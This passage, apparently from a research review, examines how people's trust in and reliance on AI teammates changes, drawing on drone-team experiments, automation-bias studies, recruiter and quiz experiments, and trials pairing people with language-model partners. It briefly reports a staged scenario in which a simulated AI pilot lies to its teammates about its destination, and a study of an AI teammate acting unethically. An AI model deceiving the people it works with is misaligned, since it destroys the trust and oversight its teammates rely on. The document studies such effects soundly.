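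Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who each completed 100 trials with four simulated drones. The drones flagged possible threats and were right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and the participants rated their trust after every trial. The model predicted each person's trust using their ratings from the first ten trials and from every tenth trial after that. Its typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models.

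For most participants, *f* was larger than *s*, so failures weighed more than successes. A large drop after a failure would not be enough to show this, because trust that is already high has more room to fall than to rise. If Maya started with α = 80 and β = 20, which puts her trust at 80%, and gave failures and successes the same weight of 20, a failure would still lower her trust by 13 percentage points and a success would raise it by only three. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) found the same pattern with a robot that cleared a table. Trust gradually rose as people watched it succeed, and the more they trusted it, the more trust they lost when it failed.

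The model did not fit everyone. Guo and Yang called some participants "oscillators" because their trust kept swinging up and down, and others "disbelievers" because they hardly trusted the drones at any point. The National Academies' committee notes that when highly reliable automation fails, people tend to split into two groups with quite different levels of trust. The average level of trust may then describe hardly anyone in either group. The committee adds that a general tendency to trust does not explain the split well.

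The model also assumes that the AI's reliability stays constant and that people learn immediately whether it succeeded. Neither is likely at work, where a software company may update an AI agent overnight and a mistake in the agent's report may surface weeks later or never. People also hear about an AI's record from colleagues, and *TIP* (2023) adds this to the same kind of model.

### Falling trust in the drone teams

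Trust fell in the third of the Arizona State drone experiments, in which a trained experimenter posed as an AI pilot. In *Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2019) recruited 44 students as navigators and photographers for 22 teams. Each team flew four missions in the first session and six in a second session one or two weeks later. After each session, both students answered 25 questions adapted from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's model of trust.

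Average trust in the pilot fell from 4.09 to 3.54 on a five-point scale. The humans trusted each other more than they trusted the pilot. They were more comfortable giving a critical task they could not monitor to each other (3.63) than to the pilot (2.67), and they wished more strongly for a good way to monitor the pilot (4.18) than for a good way to monitor each other (3.30). Even the best-performing teams enjoyed working with the pilot less after the second session than after the first.

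McNeese and colleagues also conclude that low-performing teams trusted the pilot less than other teams did. They base this on one question about whether people would tell the pilot about their own mistakes. The averages were 3.31 in low-performing teams, 4.35 in medium-performing teams and 3.79 in high-performing teams, and only the difference between low and medium was significant. Even if the link is real, distrust may have caused the poor performance or resulted from it, as the researchers point out.

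Experience alone may not have lowered trust. The researchers staged failures throughout the experiment, and the cyber-attack, in which the pilot lied about its destination, came in the last ten minutes of the final mission. Only 41% of teams dealt with it successfully. Participants filled in the second questionnaire after that mission, so they may have been rating a teammate that had just lied to them. A lie could damage trust differently from an honest mistake, since Webb and Hunt treat integrity as separate from capability and predictability. *The Effect of AI Teammate Ethicality on Trust Outcomes and Individual Performance* found that a supposed AI teammate's unethical actions significantly affected nearly every measure of trust.

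Every team's pilot failed at some point, so it is unclear how much trust would have fallen without the failures. Some of the fall could have come from boredom or tiredness, as the second session lasted about seven hours. A comparison group without failures would help to separate these causes. Freel et al. (2025) included one in an experiment with 364 people, who saw an image classifier make errors at the beginning, at the end, at random or not at all.

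The fall is also statistically borderline. The text calls it significant, but the main results table gives p = .051 for the change between sessions, just above the usual threshold of .05. The performance groups in this analysis leave out two teams that scored well but overcame few failures.

The paper defines 1 as "strongly agree" in one place and "strongly disagree" in another. If the first definition were right, every finding would be reversed. The second is much more likely, because under the first, participants would have wanted to monitor each other more than the pilot, and the best teams would have felt more and more that the pilot was a real person.

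The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that people lose trust in an AI teammate that repeatedly fails and then deceives them. It provides little evidence about how trust changes when the AI mostly works.

### Trust over several sessions

In *A Predictive Model of Human Trust Evolution Over Time in AI-Based Recommendations*, Fer, Lafond and colleagues (2025) followed 53 people through five sessions, with two days between sessions. In each session, they looked for soldiers in 30 images. They gave an answer, saw the AI's recommendation and then made a final decision. They rated their trust in the AI from 1 to 7 before the first image and after every ten images. They got feedback the next day, but only some learned how well the AI had done.

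The ratings varied most in the first session, which suggests that people were still making up their minds. After that, the best predictor of a person's trust was the rating they had given before seeing any images. The researchers' model explained 70% of the variation in trust with this rating and 52% without it. They do not report whether average trust rose or fell, so the study is evidence only that trust becomes more stable. Part of the link between initial and later ratings may come from how people use a rating scale, since someone who avoids high numbers will probably avoid them every time.

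In another recent study, people's earlier attitudes made no difference. For *Out of sync*, Nixon, Choi and colleagues (2026) added an AI teammate called Alex Ivy to the weekly group chats of 17 student teams for five weeks. Alex, which was built on Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, decided when to contribute. In nine teams it questioned ideas when the group agreed too quickly, and in eight it encouraged quiet members to speak.

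After each session, the 48 students rated how helpful Alex was. Their ratings rose in sessions when Alex wrote more and fell when it wrote less. How much they had trusted AI before the study predicted neither their ratings nor how these changed. This does not necessarily contradict Fer and colleagues, who asked people the same question about trust each time, whereas Nixon and colleagues compared students' general trust in AI with their later ratings of one AI's helpfulness. An AI can be helpful without being trusted, so Nixon and colleagues' study shows only that people keep revising their opinion of a language-model teammate.

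Students rated the encouraging version of Alex less helpful in every session analysed, and some called it an "annoying cheerleader". Yet the teams that worked with it rated their own collaboration lower than the other teams rated theirs at first, and higher by the end. A test after one session would have missed this change. The researchers cannot tell whether Alex gradually helped these teams or they bonded by putting up with it.

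Nixon and colleagues also cite Schmutz and colleagues, who concluded that trust in AI teammates often declines because people overestimate the AI at first. Guo and Yang's model predicts this decline for people like Tom. As AI systems become more reliable, trust should settle at a higher level, but people's expectations may rise too.

### Repairing trust after an error

In Guo and Yang's model, only further successes can restore trust, and this may take a long time. The AI needs four successes to make up for one failure if Maya's trust is 60%, and 23 if it is 90%. Researchers have therefore studied whether an AI can win back trust faster by apologising, explaining what happened or promising to do better.

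Apologies, explanations, denials and promises have had mixed results in repairing trust after an error, and none has proved better than the rest. Webb and Hunt summarise a 2022 review by Esterwood and Robert, which found that apologies work better soon after the error and that explanations work less well when the error was severe. Denials succeed in some studies and fail in others. The effect of promises is unclear, partly because researchers often test them together with an apology or an explanation.

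The effect of an explanation on trust also depends on what the AI did wrong. In an online experiment by Zhang, Flathmann and colleagues (2024), an explanation increased people's trust in an AI teammate that had disobeyed an order but reduced their trust in one that had lied. Perhaps people can accept that a teammate had a good reason to disobey, while an explanation for a lie confirms that it was deliberate.

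An apology does not make an AI more reliable. If an AI misreads one scan in ten and apologises every time, a radiologist who forgives it is no better off, and may stop checking its work. It would be more useful for the AI to explain which scans it tends to get wrong, so that she could trust it less with those and more with others. Researchers who study trust repair should therefore measure whether the AI is reliable enough to justify the trust it regains, as well as how much it regains.

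### Enough trust for the job

Webb and Hunt propose aiming for *satisficing* trust, trust that is good enough for the task at hand. They argue that research on repairing trust focuses on obvious mistakes, while trust can also change gradually or because the situation changes. In an experiment they describe, 22 people each searched a large room with two robots, and the researchers deliberately interrupted communications. One participant complained that the robot had not come to help and said, "Once you've broken the trust, there is no trust."

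Under their proposal, a robot would estimate its teammates' trust during a mission from signs such as how often they override it or give it tasks. If they trusted it too little for the next task, it could explain itself or stay closer to them. If they trusted it too much, it could warn them about its limits. The team could also reduce the trust the task requires by giving a human more control. For example, a person might take over an unreliable drone when it flies near civilians but let a slow rover map an empty building by itself.

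This framework is more sensible than trying to restore trust after every error, because people are sometimes right to trust a robot less. But Webb and Hunt do not test it as a whole, and it depends on behavioural measures of trust, which are ambiguous. A robot designed to raise trust whenever a mission needs it could also lead someone to dismiss a justified doubt.

Giving a human more control avoids that danger because nobody has to be persuaded. However, it works only if the person who takes over knows what is going on and can still do the job, and Bainbridge's argument is a reason to doubt both.

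## When do people rely on an AI too much or too little?

People tend to over-rely on an AI that is usually right, because they stop checking it. They tend to under-rely on an AI when they have seen it make mistakes or are confident in their own judgment. But accepting an AI's answer without checking it is sometimes sensible, so behaviour alone rarely shows whether someone relies on an AI too much.

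### Complacency and automation bias

*Complacency* is checking an automated system less than one should because it usually works. *Automation bias* is using a system's output instead of looking for information oneself. For example, a pharmacist might use software that screens prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations and suggests doses. She is complacent if she stops looking over the prescriptions the software has passed. She shows automation bias if she dispenses the dose it suggests without looking at the patient's weight, which is on the same screen.

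An *error of omission* is a failure to act because the system gave no warning. The pharmacist makes one if she misses a dangerous drug combination because the software didn't flag it. An *error of commission* is acting on wrong advice, such as dispensing a wrong dose because the software suggested it.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier studies, concludes that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. Complacency occurs when people do several things at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. It affects both experts and beginners, and simple practice does not eliminate it. Training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, which affects teams as well as individuals. A second person may therefore be a poor safeguard, especially if both assume the software has already done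 the checking.

### Misses and false alarms

A warning system can stay silent when something is wrong (a *miss*) or sound when nothing is (a *false alarm*). Each error damages a different habit. *Compliance* is responding promptly when the alarm sounds. *Reliance*, in the narrow sense used by alarm researchers, is assuming that all is well while the alarm is silent.

Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, tracked the eye movements of 39 student pilots flying a simulated drone. The pilots searched a camera image for targets and also watched gauges for system failures, ten of which occurred. One group had no aid, and each of the other three had a different alarm for the failures. One alarm was perfect, one gave three false alarms and missed one failure, and one missed three failures and gave one false alarm. The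 pilots knew which kind of error to expect, but not how often it would occur.

| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent looking at the gauges | 13% | 6% | 11% | 19% |
| Delay before looking at the gauges, when busy | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4 s |
| Failures detected, when busy | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |

Pilots whose alarm mostly missed failures kept looking at the gauges, which left less time for the camera image, but they reacted quickly when the alarm sounded. Pilots with frequent false alarms took about four times as long to look at the gauges after an alarm, and then spent several more seconds making sure the failure was real. They also watched the gauges about twice as much as pilots with the perfect alarm, even though their alarm missed only one failure. False alarms therefore partly damaged both the habit of responding quickly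 to the alarm and the habit of relying on its silence. When the pilots were busy, both imperfect alarms were worse than no alarm. Each group had only about ten pilots, however, so these figures are rough.

False alarms might affect people differently from misses simply because they are more noticeable. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, tested this by making the two equally noticeable. Sixty-eight people monitored drones with a collision-avoidance aid that tended either to miss dangers or to give false alarms. People complied more with the aid that tended to miss dangers, and relied more on the silence of the aid that tended to give false alarms. A trust questionnaire would not have revealed this difference, because both kinds of error lowered trust by a similar amount.

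Both groups were behaving sensibly, at least in part. It makes sense to respond quickly to an alarm that rarely sounds without reason, and people can attend to other work when an alarm rarely misses anything. People therefore can't judge how far to rely on an aid from a single accuracy figure. Suppose a collision aid monitors 1,010 encounters between aircraft, ten of them dangerous. It sounds in nine of the dangerous encounters and in 50 of the safe ones. The aid is right 95% of the time overall, but only 9 of its 59 alarms (15%) are real, while it is right in 950 of the 951 encounters where it stays silent. A pilot can safely rely on the silence and has good reason to doubt each alarm. She should still check every alarm, because a collision is far worse than an unnecessary look.

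### Why people reject an AI that is right

People often stop relying on an aid after seeing it fail. *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis* (Abbass, Petraki and colleagues, 2015) summarises experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people who had never used an aid tended to assume it was trustworthy. Once they had worked with it, they used it too little, even when it outperformed them. They stopped underusing it when they received continuous feedback comparing its performance with their own. Presumably they had noticed the aid's mistakes more than their own.

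In *Factors that affect trust and reliance on an automated aid*, an experiment with a simulated agricultural vehicle, people judged the aid less reliable when its errors were more recent. Distrust can also spread from one machine to another. *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment* (Jackson, 2026) found that when people monitored two drones at once, an unreliable drone made them trust and use a perfectly reliable one less. One unreliable AI agent could similarly reduce people's trust in the other agents on a team and their use of them.

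However, seeing an AI make errors does not always make people rely on it less. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviewed six studies, only one of which deliberately exposed people to AI errors. In that study, reliance fell less than trust ratings did.

According to PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, an article on patient safety, people who are confident in their own decisions are less prone to automation bias. This confidence can also lead them to reject good advice.

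Players in a quiz tournament relied on AI too much in some cases and too little in others. For *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) recruited 23 experienced trivia players, who formed nine teams and played 24 games. Each team chose two AI agents per round from a pool of 16. The agents used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are far weaker than today's.

On some questions, any player, including the AI agents, could buzz in, and a wrong answer ended the whole team's chance at the question. Teams could mute an agent for the rest of the game. One agent answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the answer was "Christ", and its team asked to mute it immediately. Muting helped eight of the nine teams. Compared with the best possible timing, which is known only in hindsight, 73% of muting decisions came too late and 18% too early. The early ones came about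 ten questions too soon on average, in rounds of 20. Teams therefore over-relied on agents more often than they under-relied on them, but when they under-relied, they lost an agent for much of the round.

On other questions, the humans agreed on an answer, saw both agents' suggestions, and then gave a final answer. They were right 42.8% of the time at first and 81.7% at the end. Always choosing the better of the two agents' answers would have scored 77.6%. Teams failed to adopt a right AI answer in 3.9% of the cases where it could have helped them, and gave up a right answer for a wrong AI one in 1.7% of the cases where they had been right. Gor and colleagues conclude that under-reliance was the main problem. But both rates are low, and with 1,440 decisions overall, each amounts to a few dozen cases at most.

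Under-reliance was far higher, at 64.5%, when one agent agreed with the team's wrong answer and the other had the right one. Gor and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. That may be too harsh, since one agent supported the team's answer and only one opposed it. Self-confidence probably mattered too, because strong teams tended to under-rely on the agents and weak teams to over-rely on them.

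### Does a better AI make people try less?

Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that a better AI can lead to worse decisions because people put in less effort. In a simplified version of the argument, a right decision is worth $100 to a recruiter, and checking carefully takes effort she values at $10 but always gives the right answer. If the AI is right 80% of the time, accepting its advice is worth $80 on average and checking is worth $90, so she checks and is always right. If the AI improves to 95%, accepting its advice is worth $95 on average, so she stops checking. She is then better off, even though she is wrong 5% of the time.

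To test this, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and decide whom to interview for a software job, judging only by mathematical ability. The applications used data from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so the right answers were known. Dell'Acqua randomly assigned each recruiter either no AI or one that was right about 75%, 85% or almost 100% of the time, and the instructions told recruiters how accurate their AI was. They got feedback on the first 12 applications, and the analysis covers the other 32. More accurate recruiters earned a larger bonus, up to $20.

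| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Near-perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Right decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |

The evidence is weak for Dell'Acqua's conclusion that recruiters with the 85% AI "fell asleep" and did worse than those with the 75% AI. The two groups' rates of correct decisions differed by one percentage point, which could easily be chance (p = .52). Recruiters with the 75% AI did better on a score that also took their confidence into account, but the difference was only borderline significant (p = .06 or .05, depending on the adjustments).

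The difference in time is much clearer, but it comes from the 75% AI, which made recruiters spend 50% longer on each application. Recruiters with the 85% AI spent about as long as those with no AI, so the result does not quite show that a good AI makes people lazy.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that recruiters whose AI was 85% accurate would have done far better by accepting all of its advice. The averages imply that, in every 100 applications, they corrected about 8 of its 15 mistakes but overruled about 18 of its 85 correct answers. They over-relied on the AI in roughly half of the cases where it was wrong, but under-reliance caused more errors. Recruiters whose AI was 75% accurate overruled it more often and gained almost no accuracy, because they introduced nearly as many mistakes as they fixed.

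Collins also doubts that the difference between the 75% and 85% groups would replicate. Besides giving different accuracy figures, the instructions described one AI as making "a few mistakes" and the other as making "some mistakes", so either the numbers or the wording may have influenced the recruiters.

Dell'Acqua's model assumes that a recruiter's checking always gives the right answer, but the actual recruiters were wrong more than a quarter of the time without AI. Dell'Acqua assumes this for simplicity and expects the same tension without it, but extra effort helps only if people can find the AI's mistakes. Experience did not guarantee good use of the AI. The near-perfect AI raised accuracy by 11 points among recruiters who reported considerable experience and by 17 points among the others.

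### When is it rational not to check?

Vasconcelos (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argues that over-reliance is a strategic choice, in which people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against what they would gain, rather than an inevitable feature of human thinking. This is consistent with the finding that instructions do not prevent automation bias, since telling people to be careful does not make checking quicker.

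A simple rule is that checking is worthwhile if

AI's error rate × share of errors a check would catch × cost of an uncaught error > cost of checking

Suppose an AI agent writes reports for Priya, and 2% of them contain a serious error. A check takes her ten minutes and catches half of these errors. If an uncaught error takes five hours (300 minutes) to fix, checking saves her 0.02 × 0.5 × 300 = 3 minutes per report on average, which is less than the ten minutes it takes. If an error takes 50 hours to fix, checking saves her 30 minutes per report on average, so the check is worth doing.

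Checking an AI's answer takes reading time, and *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) also counts the effort of correcting the answer if it is wrong. The recruiters' results suggest counting the risk of changing a right answer too.

One weakness of this argument is that the person who saves the effort may not be the person harmed by the mistake. A recruiter who skips a check saves a few seconds, but an applicant may lose an interview. Her choice may be rational for her but still be over-reliance from the applicant's or the employer's point of view. Priya also needs to know the AI's error rate, but she may not notice when it rises if she never checks the AI's reports.

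The usual formulas for over-reliance count every wrong AI answer that a person accepts. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) calls this *outcome-graded* reliance, because it depends on whether the AI turned out to be right. The paper instead proposes *strategy-graded* reliance, under which people should defer to the AI when they can expect it to do better than they would. For example, if an AI reads 95% of scans correctly and a radiologist reads 85%, and she cannot tell which scans it gets wrong, her best strategy is to accept every answer. The usual formulas would give her an over-reliance rate of 100%, because she would accept all of the AI's wrong answers.

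She may be able to do better if something on the scan hints that the AI is wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore compares people with an ideal decision-maker who makes the best use of the available information. It also uses a second ideal decision-maker, who must follow the AI as often as the real person does but chooses the best cases for doing so. The gap between the two ideals shows how much is lost by following the AI too often or too rarely, and the gap between the second ideal and the real person shows how much is lost by following it in the wrong cases. Ana and Cleo followed the same AI equally often, so their very different results came from the cases in which they followed it.

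Before researchers can say that someone relies on an AI too much or too little, they need to know how often the AI is right in similar cases and how often the person would be right alone. They also need to know what the person could have noticed at the time, how much effort checking takes, and how serious a mistake would be.

Ranes and colleagues found that 17 military aviators used automation about equally whether it was 70% or 90% reliable. The aviators may have been poorly calibrated, or they may not have noticed the difference in trials of only five minutes. Ranes and colleagues suggest that they may have considered both versions good enough.

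The aviators scored about one point higher for every additional 10% of the time that they left the automation on, although they did not find the work any less demanding. The automation may not have caused the higher scores, because the aviators chose when to use it. They kept it on longer when they had switched it on themselves than when a prompt had suggested it. The experiment had no trials without automation, so it doesn't show how well they would have managed four tasks by hand. If even the 70% version did better than a busy aviator, the aviators were right to use it as much as the 90% version.

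## How does an AI member change communication, trust and awareness across the team?

An AI team member can change how people communicate with each other, as well as how they deal with the AI. In the drone experiments, teams did best when the pilot asked for and passed on information at the right time, and a pilot that did this badly made the whole team perform worse. Whether people believed the pilot was artificial seems to have mattered much less.

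### Pushing and pulling information

*Pushing* information means sending it before anyone asks, and *pulling* it means asking for it. The photographer in the drone task pushes if she writes "I need 2,000 feet for the next target" while the drone is still on its way. If she doesn't, the pilot has to pull the information from her. Pulling takes two messages instead of one, and it works only if the pilot notices that the information is missing. The photographer can push only if she knows what the pilot will need and when, so pushing is also a sign of awareness.

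*Entrainment* happens when one member's habits change everyone else's over time. If a pilot asks for the altitude well before every target, the photographer may start sending it unasked. If a pilot never volunteers information, the others may get used to asking for everything or stop planning ahead. *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* names entrainment as one of the most important findings of the three drone experiments.

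### Believing that the pilot is an AI

In the first experiment, every pilot was human, but the navigator and photographer in 10 of the 20 teams believed their pilot was an AI. *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* reports that these teams planned less than the others and were less efficient at the targets. The efficiency score starts at 1,000 and drops by one point for every second the drone spends at a target and by 200 for a bad or missed photo. The article concludes that merely believing a teammate is not human makes it harder to plan and to anticipate what others need.

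The effect looks smaller in an earlier report on the same experiment, *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016). The two groups had almost identical overall scores (256 with a supposed AI and 259 without) and did not differ significantly in planning, number of messages or how predictable their communication was. People who believed the pilot was an AI liked it better, were keener to work with it again and felt less workload by the last mission. Members of their teams also made more suggestions to each other (696 compared with 511), though this difference did not reach the usual threshold for significance. Cooke and colleagues interpret the extra suggestions as a wish to control the machine.

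It is also unclear how many participants believed the pilot was an AI. When the researchers asked afterwards whether they had ever suspected that the pilot was human, 90% of the navigators and photographers in the "AI" teams said yes. The question may have suggested the idea to them. But if many had already guessed that the pilot was human, the experiment would underestimate the effect of believing that a teammate is an AI.

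The two accounts also differ on the comparison group. In one, all three members met before the missions, while in the other, the navigator and photographer were told only that the pilot was at another site. If the three did meet, the meeting alone could have helped them plan. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that belief changes how a team works.

### A working AI pilot

The second experiment used a real AI pilot, which the Air Force Research Laboratory had built on ACT-R, a computer model of human thinking. The pilot had a vocabulary of 58,000 words but could not handle all the ways people phrase things, so the researchers gave its teammates a template for their messages. In four missions it stopped responding even to well-formed messages, and the researchers had to estimate the missing scores.

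The researchers compared it with novice human pilots and with an expert, an experimenter who followed a script for asking the right person for the right information at the right time. Cooke and colleagues report these averages:

| | AI pilot | Novice human pilot | Expert human pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team score (maximum 1,000) | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score (maximum 1,000) | 608 | 765 | 854 |
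| Efficiency at targets (maximum 1,000) | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Quality of coordination, from 1 to 5 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| Status updates | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Questions about others' status, first and last mission | 5.5, 5.8 | 14.2, 7.4 | 17.9, 12.7 |

Teams with the AI pilot scored about as well overall as teams with a novice, and the difference could easily be chance. But the AI pilot's teams were less efficient at the targets, and both groups did much worse than teams with the expert. Only the expert's teams improved over the missions, while teams with the AI pilot got worse.

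The researchers scored team situation awareness by whether a team dealt with unexpected events, such as a new target. The odds of success were about four times as high with the expert as with a novice, and about seven times as high as with the AI. The AI and novice groups did not differ significantly, but each had only ten teams, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

Teams with the AI pilot gave the fewest status updates and also asked the fewest questions. These counts suggest that they communicated less overall, not that they requested more information than they volunteered, as Cooke and colleagues conclude. Unlike the other teams, they did not ask fewer questions with practice, but they asked so few at the start that the number could hardly drop.

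Some of the shortage of updates may be because the pilot sent few messages, which count as part of the team's communication. The expert's teams provide better evidence of entrainment. The expert's score stayed level over the missions while the team's score rose, so the improvement probably came from the navigator and photographer. They had no special training in coordination and apparently learned it by working with someone who did it well.

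### Failures and the cyber-attack

In the third experiment, every team had an experimenter posing as an AI pilot, so there was no comparison with teams whose pilot was openly human. *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* reports 20 teams, while the 2019 study of trust by McNeese, Demir and colleagues reports 22. Over ten missions, the teams' scores and coordination improved, and members sent more information without being asked and requested less. People learned to anticipate each other's needs even though the pilot had a limited vocabulary.

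Teams overcame automation failures and autonomy failures more often than the cyber-attack, which only 41% overcame. The attack came late in the busiest mission, so tiredness and workload may explain part of the difference.

As the missions went on, teams overcame more of the automation failures but fewer of the autonomy failures. When a display fails, a teammate can send the missing information. But *An Empirical Exploration of Resilience in Human-Autonomy Teams* explains that in an autonomy failure, the pilot sometimes gave the others wrong information. Someone has to doubt the pilot before anyone can help, and practice at exchanging routine messages does not teach people to do that. The later autonomy failures may also have been harder. Johnson, Demir and colleagues found in *Training and verbal communications in human autonomy teaming* that coordination training helped teams handle autonomy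 failures better.

Two teams reacted differently to the failures. In the team that performed well, all three members wrote more messages during every failure, and the team overcame each one, including the attack. In the team that performed poorly, the navigator wrote nothing during an autonomy failure, and the photographer may not have noticed the attack. This does not prove that writing more messages helps, because people who have noticed a problem have more to write about.

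### Should a team's communication follow a routine?

The researchers also measured how predictable each team's communication was. They divided a mission into minutes and recorded which of the three members sent a message in each one, regardless of its content. They then looked for sequences that recurred, such as only the navigator writing in one minute, both the pilot and photographer in the next, and nobody in the third. *Determinism* is the share of all repetitions that belong to such longer sequences. It is 0% if no sequence recurs and 100% if the communication repeats perfectly.

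In the second experiment, communication was rigid with the AI pilot, unstable with a novice and in between with the expert. The researchers conclude that moderate stability is best. They argue that a rigid team can't adapt to surprises and an unstable one has no reliable way of working together.

This is plausible, but determinism supports it only loosely. The article's example of a moderately stable team, which had an expert pilot, scores 47%, while its example of an unpredictable team in the first experiment scores 46%. Determinism also counts silence as repetition, and the example team with the AI pilot was most predictable when nobody was writing. A high score may therefore mean that a team has stopped communicating, rather than that it is sticking too closely to a routine.

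In *Team situation awareness in human-autonomy teaming*, Grimm, Demit and colleagues analysed the second experiment using *entropy*, a measure that is higher when a team reorganises its activity more. They applied it to the messages, the drone's movements and the use of the controls. The expert's teams reorganised more in all three and overcame more of the unexpected events. The novices' teams reorganised their communication less, although the earlier measure, determinism, had made it look unstable. Teams with the AI pilot were rigid by both measures, but determinism suggests that a good team is moderately flexible, while entropy suggests that it is very flexible.

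### Artificial, or bad at communicating?

The AI pilot's main weakness was working with people. In 120 test runs with simple programs in the other two seats, it scored 889, well above the average novice, but it scored only 608 with human teammates. The expert's results also show how much a pilot's communication matters in teams without an AI. A pilot who communicated better, whether human or AI, would probably have avoided much of the trouble.

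However, an AI that cannot communicate does not always make a team worse. McNeese, Schelble and colleagues (2021), in *Who/What is My Teammate*, recruited 60 people for an online game in which three players send police, fire and hazardous-materials vehicles to emergencies in a city. Teams with one or two AI members, which could not use the chat, scored higher than all-human teams. They also did better on a measure of team situation awareness that rewarded sending the right vehicles in the right order and at nearly the same time.

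People felt they understood each other less when the team included an AI member. Their ratings of the team's shared understanding averaged 75 out of 100 in all-human teams and 44 in teams with one AI member. Adding a second AI member barely changed the ratings.

The AI had practised on 200,000 rounds of the game. It could raise the awareness score just by sending its own vehicles promptly, even if its teammates knew no more than before. The ratings may exaggerate the loss of understanding, because the questionnaire included a question on whether teammates were good listeners, and these AI members could not listen.

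In another game, a highly skilled AI made teams perform worse. Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski (2025), in *Super Mario Meets AI*, studied a Nintendo game in which pairs of players have one minute to collect ingredients. *When AI Teammates Come On Board* (2024), a Harvard Business Review interview with Kogut, describes the set-up. Each of 110 pairs shared the screen with another pair and had to avoid bumping into its players. After six rounds, the game's built-in computer player replaced one member of some pairs. Playing alone, the AI collected 7.5 ingredients per round, compared with 6.4 for people, and only 3% of people did better.

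In the next round, pairs with the computer player collected 8% fewer ingredients than pairs that had stayed together. This gap halved over the following four rounds and was gone in the last one. Columbia Business School's *Understanding How AI Affects Team Performance* also reports that people anticipated each other's movements less well and collided more often. Highly skilled teams did not perform worse. Although everyone earned a bonus if the team did well, 84% of people preferred their human teammates. People also distrusted the computer player more after playing with it.

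Any unfamiliar partner might have caused the same temporary drop. Asked about this, Kogut pointed out that the neighbouring all-human pairs also got worse, but a new human who moved unexpectedly could disrupt them too. A comparison with pairs that received a new human would be more convincing. The quick recovery suggests that people were mostly getting used to a change.

The two games probably had different results because they require different kinds of coordination. In the emergency game, each player controls separate vehicles, so a fast AI rarely gets in anyone's way. In the Nintendo game, players share a small space and have to predict each other's next move.

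Simply knowing that a partner is an AI can still lower people's trust. PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026) describes games in which people could earn more by cooperating. People who knew that an AI was involved expected it not to cooperate and made the safe choice, although the AI usually chose what was best for both sides.

Presenting an AI as a colleague can also create extra work for other people. Fortune (2026) reports an experiment by the consulting firm BCG in which people reviewed the same document, supposedly written by a human employee, an AI tool or a named AI "employee". Those who thought the AI employee had written it found fewer errors, felt less accountable and were more likely to ask a colleague to review it too.

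### Working with an AI that writes fluently

Language models have removed the AI pilot's most obvious handicap. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) randomly paired 2,234 people with either another person or an AI agent that used OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model far weaker than today's. Each pair had 40 minutes to make as many good advertisements as possible for a think tank's annual report. The partners shared a chat and a workspace, in which the agent could write text and choose or generate images. The software prompted the agent every ten seconds to decide whether to act. Participants found out only afterwards whether their partner was a person or an AI.

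People with an AI partner sent 56% more messages than people with a human one, whereas the drone teams with an AI pilot had exchanged fewer updates and questions. A larger share of the messages to AI partners concerned the task, and a smaller share was social or emotional. People with an AI partner also made 73% fewer edits to the text themselves and left 58% of the writing to their partner, compared with 50% in human pairs. After people praised the AI's work, its share of the writing rose by 6.6 percentage points within a few minutes. Praise had no significant effect of this kind in human pairs. People seem to have tried out the AI, liked what it wrote and let it write more.

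Each person with an AI partner produced 50% more advertisements than each person in a human pair, but human pairs still produced more in total than human-AI pairs. Independent raters preferred the human-AI pairs' text but the human pairs' images. The human-AI pairs' texts were also more similar to one another. *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a field experiment on product development, similarly found that AI mainly improved people's ideas, while human judgment was still valuable for choosing among them.

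Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, where they appeared 4.9 million times. Although people worked together very differently in the two kinds of team, their advertisements did not differ significantly in how often they were clicked, what each click cost or how long people read the report.

Friendly conversation may help only when the partner is human. In human pairs, those who sent a larger share of social and emotional messages produced more advertisements. In human-AI pairs, these messages were associated with lower-quality advertisements, while messages about the task were associated with higher-quality ones. These are only correlations, and people who were good at working with AI may have both chatted less and made better advertisements.

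Ju and Aral cannot tell whether people behaved differently because of how the AI communicated or because they recognised it as an AI. They count 94.5% of people with an AI partner as having recognised this, but that figure includes anyone who chose the middle of the scale and may have been unsure. By the same rule, 43% of people with a human partner were counted as thinking their partner was an AI.

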